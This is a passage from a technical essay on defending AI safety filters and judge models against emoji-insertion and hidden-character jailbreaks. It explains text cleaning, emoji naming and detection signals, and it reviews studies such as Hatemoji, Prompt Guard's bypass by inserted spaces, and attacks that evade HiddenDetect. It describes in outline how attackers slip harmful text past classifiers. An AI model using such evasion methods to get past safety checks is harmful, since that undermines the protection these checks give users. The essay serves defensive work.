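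Removing invisible characters can damage ordinary writing, although it sounds like the safest of the four operations. In Persian, an invisible non-joiner (U+200C) keeps two letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with the non-joiner and "names" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without a non-joiner. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs the zero-width joiner, and its first cluster of letters looks quite wrong without it.

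Compound emoji need the zero-width joiner too. Without it, the black cat becomes a cat followed by a black square, and a family becomes a row of separate people. Removing variation selectors does less harm, because it usually changes only whether an emoji appears in colour.

*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, includes a cleaning function that shows how these choices look in practice. It performs five steps:

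1. It replaces most control characters with a visible marker.
2. It removes characters that change the direction of text.
3. It removes five zero-width characters, including the joiner and the non-joiner.
4. It marks lines that imitate the start of another speaker's turn.
5. It breaks up markers that could end a quoted block too early.

The third step damages all the Persian, Malayalam, Sinhala and emoji examples above. It also doesn't remove variation selectors, so a long run of them after a smiley would stay in the text. The order of the steps matters too, because the last step inserts a zero-width character as protection, and removing zero-width characters after it would undo that protection.

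A more careful program checks the neighbours of each invisible character before deleting it. The Unicode Consortium's rules for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, allow a non-joiner between letters that would otherwise connect, and either a joiner or a non-joiner in certain combinations of Indic letters. English letters meet neither condition, so a program can delete a joiner from the middle of "airport" without changing the spelling. For emoji, it can keep joiners that belong to a sequence on the official list, and keep a single variation selector after a character that has two styles.

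These rules aren't a perfect fit for chat messages. They cover modern everyday usage but leave out, for example, liturgical and technical writing. They also let some invisible variation through, because most of the sequences they allow in Tamil look the same with or without the extra character. But they are a much better starting point than deleting everything.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* likewise recommends looking for the specific patterns that carry hidden text instead of removing broad categories of characters. The exception is tag characters, another invisible group, which it suggests removing entirely. A small drawback is that the flag of Scotland emoji, which consists of a black flag followed by tag characters, would become a plain black flag.

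### Removing emoji and closing the gap

Rejoining means deleting an emoji and closing the gap it leaves. In the toy tokeniser from earlier, "lo🙂wer" takes several tokens, but rejoining turns it back into "lower", which takes one. Rejoining restores the original text exactly if that text had no emoji.

Part of the effect of deleting emoji can be predicted without an experiment. Wei and colleagues inserted emoji into fixed texts, and the average detection rate of the four open judges fell from 83.0% to 41.3%. If the original texts contained no emoji, deleting every emoji restores them exactly, so the rate has to return to 83.0%, apart from any randomness in the judges. This prediction doesn't apply to answers that a jailbroken model writes, because they have no earlier version to restore. Deleting the emoji would repair the words but wouldn't change anything else about the answer.

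Deleting an emoji damages the text when the emoji stands in for a word or a space. "My ✈️ leaves at noon" loses its subject, and "Great party🎉see you soon" becomes "Great partysee you soon". Replacing the emoji with a space fixes the second example but leaves "air🙂port" split as "air port".

A program can use a dictionary to decide whether to close the gap an emoji leaves or put a space there. It can join "air" and "port" because "airport" is a word, and separate "party" and "see" because "partysee" isn't. It will still make mistakes with "car🙂pet", because "carpet" and "car pet" are both possible. Slang and names are harder because many aren't in any dictionary, and a filter for offensive language has to recognise slang.

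The program should recognise and delete whole emoji sequences. If it deletes every character with the Unicode property "Emoji", it also removes the digits 0 to 9, which have this property because they form the base of the keycap emoji. "Gate 12 at 9:30" then becomes "Gate at :". If it deletes only the visible part of an emoji, it can leave invisible characters behind. For example, when a pencil emoji is removed from between "air" and "port" but its variation selector remains, the two parts look joined on the screen but still have an invisible character between them.

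Removing emoji also leaves in the spaces and other separators that Wei and colleagues tested. A program could delete all punctuation inside words too, but that would damage "don't", "well-known" and "3.5".

### Replacing emoji with their names

Replacing an emoji with its name preserves meaning that deleting it would lose. Every emoji has a short English name, such as "airplane" or "smiling face with sunglasses", which screen readers can read aloud. If the airplane emoji stands in for the word, replacing it gives the filter the complete sentence "My airplane leaves at noon", while deleting it leaves "My leaves at noon".

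A cleaning program that replaces emoji with names needs their short names, because compound emoji have no formal Unicode name. Single emoji characters do have one, but it can never change, even when usage does. The character formally named DANCER, for example, now has the short name "woman dancing". Short names may change from one version to the next, whereas the results of NFC and NFKC for existing characters stay the same in all future versions. After updating the list of names, a developer should test the filter again, because the same message may reach it in different words. An outdated list leaves the newest emoji without names.

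Emoji names describe the pictures, not what people mean by them. The Unicode Consortium explains that the honey pot emoji stands for a picture of a honey pot, not the idea of sweetness. A skull that means laughter becomes the word "skull", which could make a joke look like a threat. Search engines and keyboards use longer lists of keywords for each emoji, and a program could add these in brackets. But a message with five emoji would then reach the filter with many added guesses about meaning. The keywords also differ between languages and regions.

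Replacing an emoji with its name doesn't help when the emoji splits a word. "Air slightly smiling face port" is arguably worse than the original, because three unrelated words, one of them positive, now separate the two halves of "airport". Spaces alone made the open judges miss more texts, so a program that names emoji without rejoining the split words would leave much of the problem in place.

A sensible compromise is to decide by position. If an emoji has letters directly on both sides, the program deletes it and rejoins the word. If it stands by itself, the program replaces it with its name. This correctly gives "airport" and "My airplane leaves at noon". The emoji in "☀️flower" has a letter on only one side, so the result is "sun flower", which is nearly right. The method still fails on the party example unless the program also checks a dictionary. It fails badly in Chinese, which doesn't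 put spaces between words, so nearly every emoji in a sentence has characters on both sides.

The program has to replace emoji with their names before it removes joiners, or the man detective will become "detective male sign". It can then run NFKC, since it has already replaced the circled M with its name, and remove stray invisible characters last.

Cleaning text cannot stop attacks that work through the meaning of a request, whatever rules it uses. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a 2024 contest in which participants attacked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 behind three layers of defence: standing instructions, a filter written as an ordinary program, and a language model as a second filter. The successful attacks fell into four classes. Normalisation counters three of them, which relied on code formatting, numeric codes and split strings. The fourth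 relied on the request's meaning, which cleaning leaves intact. Emoji requests can also work this way. Gemini 1.5 Pro still gave answers with the top harmfulness rating to 55% of Cui and colleagues' requests after words had replaced the emoji.

In the same contest data, the three layers together reduced the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%. This is one of the few measured results for a defence that includes a text filter. However, it doesn't show how much normalisation would contribute on its own, and the models are old.

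### Judging the original and the cleaned text

Any cleaning step can lose information, so the filter should read both the original text and the cleaned version, and the service should block the text if the filter flags either one.

GPT-3.5's results are the best argument for checking both the original text and a version without emoji. In the experiment with fixed texts, GPT-3.5 flagged 84.3% of those with emoji and only 58.3% of the originals, so deleting the emoji first would have lowered its detection rate by 26 percentage points. The emoji made GPT-3.5 more likely to flag a text, whether or not they were a good reason to do so. If both versions were checked, GPT-3.5 would flag at least 84.3% of the texts, and the open judges would flag at least those that they had flagged in the original form.

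The price is more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge misses 60% of harmful texts with emoji and 20% of the same texts after cleaning, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts in either version:

| What the judge reads | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 60% | 5% |
| Cleaned version only | 20% | 5% |
| Both, if its errors are independent | 12% | 9.75% |
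| Both, if its errors overlap as much as possible | 20% | 5% |

The actual figures will usually fall between those in the last two rows, because the two versions share most of their words. In the worst case, where the judge never wrongly flags both versions of the same text, it would flag 10% of harmless texts. A developer can measure the actual rate on a sample of ordinary messages with emoji. If it is too high, the developer can raise the flagging threshold slightly for both versions, though this would lose some of the extra detections.

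Running the judge twice also takes more money and time, but the second run is only needed when cleaning changes the text. If, for example, one message in five contains emoji or unusual characters, judging one cleaned version adds 20% to the number of judge calls. Judging two versions, one with the emoji deleted and one with them replaced by their names, adds 40%. The calls can run at the same time, so the user needn't wait twice as long.

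A service could raise an alert when the judge gives different verdicts on the original and cleaned versions of a text. If the judge flags only the cleaned version, something in the original probably interfered with its verdict. If it flags only the original, the emoji may have carried the harmful meaning, or the judge may flag text just for containing emoji. Alerting on every text that cleaning changes would produce far too many alerts in a chat service, where people use emoji all day.

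### Why the filter and the target model must read the same text

Cleaning can make a service less safe if only the filter gets the cleaned text. For example, a message might consist of a smiley with hidden text behind it. The cleaning program removes the hidden text, and the filter correctly approves the smiley that remains. The service then sends the target model the original message, including the hidden text that the filter never checked.

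Guardrail classifiers and target models often read text differently even without a cleaning program. Hackett and colleagues point out that a classifier may have different training data, accept shorter inputs and support fewer tokens than the chat model behind it. A classifier that can't represent some characters may effectively delete them, which produces the same gap as in the smiley example. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, describes a wider problem he calls trust inheritance, in which one component accepts another's output without checking it independently. He recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until the system explicitly reclassifies it, though he didn't measure how well this defence works. *Reverse CAPTCHA* describes filtering at the tokeniser as the most robust defence, because the model then never receives the hidden content.

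The limit on input length is a particular problem for naming, because the names are longer than the emoji they replace. "Smiling face with sunglasses" is four words, so a message with a hundred emoji could grow by several hundred words. If the classifier reads only the first part of a long input, it may miss the end of the message. A developer would have to split the cleaned text into parts and run the classifier on each one.

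The simplest rule is that the service passes on only the version of the text that the filter has read and approved. For hidden characters, this means passing on the cleaned text. The target model then can't receive anything that the cleaning removed, so it becomes more important to handle joiners carefully. Deleting one can turn a Persian speaker's question about "a letter" into a question about "names".

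For emoji, it makes more sense to pass the original text to the chat model and use the versions with emoji deleted or replaced by their names only as extra input for the filter. People often want the model to see their emoji, for example when they ask what a row of emoji from a teenager means. Passing on the original is safe under the rule as long as the filter has also judged it, but this still depends on the filter reading the original well enough.

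The same reasoning applies to a judge model that checks answers. If the judge approves a cleaned answer but the service shows the user the original, the user may see something the judge would have blocked.

### A language model as the cleaner

Fixed rules can't identify a stray letter inserted into a word. Wei and colleagues tried cleaning the text with a language model, which can guess the intended word, but it failed in the only example they published.

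Wei and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo to remove unnecessary symbols from a harmful text with a mixture of characters inserted into its words. The model returned a harmless text with a quite different meaning. The judge model correctly labelled this new text safe, but in the set-up they describe, the user would then have received the original harmful text.

One example can't show how often this happens, and gpt-3.5-turbo is an old model. A newer one would probably restore most broken words correctly. Still, the failure isn't surprising, because a language model cleans a text by writing a new one that seems to fit the instruction, whereas a program simply deletes characters. Where the input is hard to read, the model fills in something plausible. A chat model's safety training may also steer it away from writing out a harmful sentence, even when its task is only to copy one. If so, it would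 be least reliable on harmful texts, which are the ones the filter needs to catch.

The example also had two separate faults: the cleaner changed the meaning, and the service released a text that the judge hadn't read. If the service had shown the user the cleaned text, the user would have received a harmless but useless answer. If the judge had also read the original, it could have flagged it.

A program can check a language model's cleaning for some of these errors. When the task is only to remove characters, every character of the output must appear in the input, in the same order. If the input is "air🙂port", the output "airport" passes this test and "harbour" fails. The test would catch a cleaner that writes new sentences, but not one that deletes the "not" from "do not open the window". To catch such deletions, the program could also list the deleted letters and reject the output if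 whole words are missing. If the output fails these checks, the service can fall back on fixed rules and the judge's verdict on the original text.

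## Detecting unusual emoji use and training filters to withstand it

Cleaning a text removes the emoji, but an emoji in an odd place is a warning sign, because few people write "air🙂port" by accident. A detector can look for odd placement without understanding the message. It can't recognise harm expressed through ordinary emoji use, so developers also have to make the filter better at interpreting emoji.

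### Four signals in one sentence

A detector could take four measurements of the harmless sentence "The airport opens at noon" and of versions with an emoji added.

The simplest measure of unusual emoji use is the number of emoji per word. Another is the number of emoji with a letter directly on each side, as in "air🙂port". The third is the number of characters per token. This example assumes that each whole word is one token, a split "airport" becomes the two tokens "air" and "port", an emoji takes three tokens, and a space belongs to the token after it.

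The fourth is perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. If the model gives the n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 10%, "airport" 0.1%, "opens" 1%, and "at" and "noon" 10% each. The product is one in 100 million, and the perplexity is about 40. That is the perplexity of a text in which every token has a one in 40 chance. For the other versions, suppose that "air" has a probability of 0.1% and "port" 1%. The emoji's first token has 1% at the end of the sentence and 0.01% anywhere else, and its other two tokens have 10% each. (All of these probabilities are invented.)

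| Version | Emoji per word | Emoji inside words | Characters per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airport opens at noon | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 40 |
| The air🙂port opens at noon | 0.20 | 1 | 2.9 | 60 |
| The airport opens at noon 🙂 | 0.20 | 0 | 3.4 | 32 |
| The 🛫 opens at noon | 0.25 | 0 | 2.7 | 37 |

Only the count of emoji inside words clearly separates the split word from the other versions. Characters per token falls regardless of where the emoji is placed. Perplexity is only slightly higher for the split word, because the emoji's later tokens are easy to predict and lower the average. A detector can reduce this problem by measuring perplexity in a short sliding window. With a three-token window, the highest value is about 460 for the split word and 100 for each of the other versions.

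### Position is a better signal than number

A threshold on emoji density, the number of emoji per word, would flag many innocent birthday greetings and miss some attacks. "Happy birthday 🎉🎉🎉🎂🎂🎂" has three emoji per word, while a long message with a single word split by an emoji has a density close to zero.

Emoji rarely appear inside words in ordinary English, though exceptions include "I❤️NY", "d🍩nut" and messages in which someone forgot the space after an emoji. A filter can clear most of these exceptions by deleting the emoji and flagging the text only if a dictionary word remains. It would flag "air🙂port", which becomes "airport", but not "d🍩nut", which becomes "dnut". Slang and languages written without spaces cause trouble for this check, as they do for text cleaning.

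Nobody appears to have published a count of how often people put emoji inside words, so a developer would have to measure this on the service's own messages. Emoji inside words should be a more reliable signal in a chat model's answers, which a judge model checks for harm, because there is hardly ever a reason for a chat model to break up a word with an emoji unless the user asked for it.

Nobody seems to have tested this signal against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could switch to another separator, and Wei and colleagues found that other characters lowered detection too. Extending the rule to every symbol inside a word except hyphens and apostrophes would catch those.

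Neither signal detects an emoji that replaces a word. "The 🛫 opens at noon" has one emoji with a space on each side, like many ordinary messages. This gap is serious because, in Cui and colleagues' tests, replacing sensitive words accounted for more of the effect than decoration did.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a service receives 200,000 messages containing emoji, and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the 199,900 harmless messages would flag 95 attacks and 1,999 harmless messages. Only about one in 22 of its 2,094 alarms would be correct.

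Accuracy alone does not show this problem. The detector classifies 99.0% of the emoji messages correctly, but a detector that never flagged a message would classify 99.95% correctly.

The false-positive rate matters more than the detection rate here, as three invented detectors show:

| Attacks caught | Harmless emoji messages flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
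|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 1,999 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 60% | 0.02% | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The last detector misses 40 attacks, but it raises few enough alarms for a person to read them all. A detector that counts emoji inside words might perform similarly, if such emoji are as rare in ordinary messages as they seem to be.

A service shouldn't block messages on a signal that is wrong 21 times out of 22, but it can use the signal to choose which messages get a slower, more expensive check. Sending 2,094 messages out of a million to a stronger judge costs little. If that judge confirmed 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, about 86 real alarms and 20 false ones would remain. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is optimistic when emoji cause errors in both.

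### Filters that count characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the average number of characters per token to detect encoded text. Tokenisers have few long entries for such text, so they split it into many short tokens. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple cipher, so the average drops from 4.8 to 2.1 characters per token.

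They took 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections and encoded each in five ways, including Base64 and reversed text. For each of four tokenisers, they chose the threshold that best separated plain from encoded text. The thresholds ranged from 2.69 to 2.92, and the filter classified 99.7% to 99.9% of all the texts correctly.

Zychlinski and Kainan don't give a false-positive rate, but their other figures imply one. When they compared plain prompts with one encoding at a time, the filter using GPT-4o's tokeniser was 99.6% accurate for four of the five encodings. The accuracy was probably identical because the filter caught nearly all the encoded texts and made its mistakes on the plain prompts, which were the same each time. Plain prompts made up half of each comparison, so about 0.8% of them were wrongly flagged. The same calculation gives about 0.4% for Llama 3.2's tokeniser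 and 1.2% for Gemma 3's. At 0.8%, a service would get about 8,000 false alarms per million ordinary messages.

None of the five encodings used emoji, and the airport sentences suggest that the method would work poorly on emoji. The sentence with an emoji in place of "airport" is harmless, but it has 2.7 characters per token, which is below the threshold for GPT-4o's tokeniser. In a long text, one word split by an emoji would barely change the average.

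For partly encoded texts, the same researchers suggest applying the threshold to a short moving window, and their example uses five tokens. A window around "air🙂port" has 1.8 characters per token and one ending with the innocent smiley after "noon" has 2.0, so the filter would flag both. Windows also give a long text more chances to trigger a false alarm. If 100 independent windows each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The paper gives no false-positive rate for windows.

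Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so this measure can wrongly flag it. The proposed remedy is to run a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which is mainly English. It often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens, each of which produces at least one character when decoded alone. The decoded pieces are then longer in total than the original text, which identifies the text as non-English. Emoji that GPT-2's tokeniser splits also lengthen the decoded text, so English messages with emoji would need a separate rule.

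The published tests don't include an attacker who knows about the filter and tries to stay above the threshold.

### Perplexity filters

Researchers have tested perplexity filters more thoroughly, mostly against strings of odd characters or words that a program has optimised to break a model's safeguards. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that such a filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text, but poorly against one that produced readable text. It also warns that these filters can wrongly flag code, web addresses and mathematics, which have high perplexity without being attacks.

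A perplexity threshold is hard to choose even for ordinary prose. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a 2024 survey of attacks on generative models, cites a finding by Alon and Kamfonas that filtering on perplexity alone could produce many false positives. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured the perplexity of 21 texts before and after an attack. The average rose in nine of them and the maximum in only two. Perplexity also varied so much among ordinary texts that any threshold would have led to many errors, and the researchers consider the filter useful only alongside other defences.

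Perplexity is one of the few signals that have been tested against attackers who know about the defence. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested prompts optimised for both attack success and low perplexity. These prompts almost always passed a filter that measured the perplexity of the whole text, but only about 20% passed one that used a moving window. Both results are for optimised strings on models from 2023.

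None of these results come from tests on emoji. A rare emoji may have high perplexity in a harmless message because the model has seen few examples of it, while a smiley at the end of a sentence is easy to predict. Also measuring characters per token may help somewhat. Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity from three small models didn't clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones, but perplexity and characters per token together did. Combining the two would still not show whether an emoji had replaced a word.

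### Training a filter on emoji: Hatemoji

A filter can recognise a word replaced by an emoji only if it can interpret the emoji. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) trained such a filter to detect hate speech, several years before the tests of judge models.

They first wrote a test suite of 3,930 short statements covering seven uses of emoji. In four, emoji replace a verb, the name of a group, an insulting description, or two of these at once. In the other three, a hostile emoji follows a neutral sentence, a friendly emoji follows a hateful one, or emoji replace letters within a word. The suite has 2,126 original statements and 1,804 variants with small edits. Many of these edits make a hateful statement harmless, which exposes a model that reacts to the emoji alone.

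To improve the filter, the researchers asked ten people to write sentences with emoji that the model would misclassify. They retrained the model on the results and repeated the process twice, collecting 5,912 examples in three weeks. Half of the examples were edited copies with the opposite label, so the model couldn't learn that a particular emoji always meant hate.

The table shows the share of test-suite statements classified correctly by Perspective, Google's commercial moderation tool, and by the researchers' own model before and after the three rounds:

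| Statements | Perspective | Before emoji training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69% | 78% | 87% |
| All hateful | 71% | 77% | 90% |
| All harmless | 65% | 80% | 82% |
| Hateful, group replaced by an emoji | 14% | 33% | 83% |
| Hateful, two words replaced by emoji | 0% | 3% | 77% |

The largest gains came where counting emoji is useless. The model also did slightly better on harmless statements, so it hadn't simply become more likely to flag emoji.

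One round of training, with about 2,000 examples, produced nearly all the improvement. On a separate set of deliberately difficult emoji examples, the model's F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after that round, then stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. The score on text without emoji hardly changed, going from 0.85 to 0.84.

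The suite includes neutral sentences with no emoji, such as "My new manager is a woman". After the first and second rounds, the model still wrongly labelled more than half of these hateful, which would be intolerable in a real service.

The writers attacked the model as it improved, so the project tests the model against people who adapt. At first, over 60% of their sentences fooled it. That share fell by 24 percentage points after one round of retraining, but by only one more after the next. More than a third of the attempts still worked, even though the writers couldn't compute which change would mislead the model most, as an attacker could.

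Hatemoji tests emoji that replace a letter, but not emoji inserted between the letters of an otherwise whole word. When an emoji replaced a letter, the retrained models caught between 83% and 91% of hateful statements but still struggled with harmless ones. Short hateful statements also differ from long answers containing dangerous instructions. Hatemoji's method would be easier to apply to emoji insertion than its figures, and the matched harmless examples are probably the most useful part of the method.

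### Prompt Guard and its successor

Prompt Guard is a small guardrail classifier that Meta released in July 2024 to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. Researchers at Cisco gave it 450 such prompts, and it flagged all of them. After they inserted spaces into the words, it flagged only one. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, classifies the weakness as a hazard because nobody had reported harm.

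The initial 100% result is weak evidence of the classifier's quality, because the test contained no harmless prompts. Meta later found that the first version raised too many false alarms.

Cisco found the weakness by comparing the classifier's embedding table with that of the model Meta built it from. Training had barely changed the rows for single letters, emoji and other symbols. This suggests that Meta's training examples contained few emoji, or that emoji made little difference to the labels. It doesn't prove that emoji would mislead the classifier, because later layers can learn to handle a token whose row stays the same, and the average change across all rows was also tiny.

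Meta released the successor, Prompt Guard 2, in April 2025. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes four changes: more varied training data, a narrower focus on explicit jailbreak techniques, a training objective that penalises overconfident mistakes, and a tokenisation fix to counter inserted spaces and fragmented words.

They compared the versions on English prompts, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The first version caught 21.2% of attacks. The larger new model caught 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%.

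The improvement does not show up in a more common summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The AUC was 0.987 for the first version and 0.98 for its larger successor. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause too many false alarms for any service to use.

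Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for a filter that reads every message. With 100 attacks in a million messages, the larger new model would catch 97 or 98 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Chennabasappa and colleagues also tested the model on recorded sessions in which AI agents encountered prompt injections. It reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%.

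These figures measure all four changes together, so they don't show how much the tokenisation fix contributed. The main comparison used Meta's private test data, and none of the reported results are for emoji.

### Changing the tokeniser

*Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) describes how Prompt Guard 2 prepares text. It deletes spaces, applies NFKC normalization and then splits the text into tokens with Unigram. Deleting the space turns "lo wer" back into "lower". The steps listed in the paper don't remove emoji, so "lo🙂wer" would stay split unless a separate program rejoined it first.

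Unigram gives every vocabulary entry a probability and chooses the split whose log probabilities have the highest sum. Byte-pair encoding instead applies its merges in a fixed order. Suppose the log probabilities are −9 for "lower", −8 for "low" and −5 for "er". Unigram keeps the word intact because "low" plus "er" scores only −13. If an emoji is inserted after "lo", Unigram can't choose "lower" whatever its score, because the entry no longer matches the text.

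Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, tested classifiers on words slightly altered with extra letters. Classifiers that used byte-pair encoding or WordPiece tokenisers were vulnerable, but those that used Unigram were not. Unigram can still find a familiar word inside a longer string if splitting the string that way gives the best total score. However, a classifier's tokeniser usually comes with its base model, so the comparison may partly reflect other differences between the models.

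Unigram doesn't protect a classifier from every change to the text. Chester found prompts that Prompt Guard 2 labelled safe because its tokeniser cut them into misleading pieces, while a chat model with a different tokeniser could still understand them. He used a small number of prompts, gives no success rate, and notes that he can't guarantee a chat model will obey such a prompt. His result still shows that an attacker who studies the tokeniser can find gaps in Unigram's protection.

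Changing the tokeniser can guarantee protection when the dangerous tokens form a fixed list. Chat models reserve some tokens to mark, for example, where a user's message begins, and attackers try to forge these markers. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested 16,415 altered versions of them. Without a defence, 27.3% produced a reserved token, but none did with a tokeniser that never produces one from a user's text. Emoji insertion has no fixed list of tokens to block, because it can split any word into ordinary tokens.

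### Training on varied tokens

A developer could also train the filter on the same text split in different ways, without changing the tokeniser. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. A word with n letters can be split in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is 16 for "lower" and 64 for "airport". Training can cover only a random sample of these splits, but this might be enough to teach the filter that the pieces belong to the same word.

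Chat models already cope with many unusual token splits, but they do worse when the characters change as well. Training a filter on varied splits of the same text would therefore probably help less with emoji than training it on texts that contain them. The examples should include as many harmless texts as harmful ones, with emoji in the same kinds of places, because otherwise the filter may learn to flag any text with emoji.

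Nobody appears to have published a test of how a safety filter with either kind of training handles emoji inside words. A good test would use emoji and separators absent from the training data. It would also let an attacker try new variations against the finished filter, as Hatemoji did.

### Detectors that read the target model's activations

Some detectors examine a target model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads a prompt. This could help when emojis replace words, because a chat model that understands an emoji may represent its meaning internally even when the text looks innocent to a separate filter. Only someone who runs the model can build such a detector.

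HiddenDetect compares the model's activations at the last token of a prompt with the direction they tend to take when the model is about to refuse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on 500 harmless prompts and 500 jailbreaks in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). They set the threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm, and assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the detector.

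The attacker optimised each jailbreak to succeed while also looking harmless to HiddenDetect. On Llama 2 7B, 81% of the jailbreaks succeeded. The share that both succeeded and escaped detection is

success rate × (1 − detection rate)

and this came to 78%, which implies a detection rate of about 4%. On Vicuna 7B, another older model, both shares were 90%, so the detector caught practically nothing.

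Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that records, at every layer, which harmless prompts from a fixed collection have activations most similar to those of the prompt being checked. It then looks for unusual changes in this pattern from layer to layer. The idea is that a jailbreak starts out close to harmful requests and moves towards harmless ones, while a harmless prompt stays close to other harmless prompts throughout.

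This detector caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B. It wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, but only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about a bomb-shaped cake. It still caught 85% of jailbreaks on Vicuna 7B when the attacker knew how it worked. That is far better than HiddenDetect, although a different attacker might find a weakness these researchers missed.

The 5% false-positive rate would be a heavy burden in practice, producing about 10,000 false alarms for 95 real ones among the 200,000 emoji messages in the earlier example. The rate could be even higher for emoji messages, because a harmless message full of emoji may look unusual compared with a reference collection written in plain words. Adding ordinary emoji messages to that collection would be a sensible precaution, and measuring false alarms on a separate set of such messages would show whether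 this worked.
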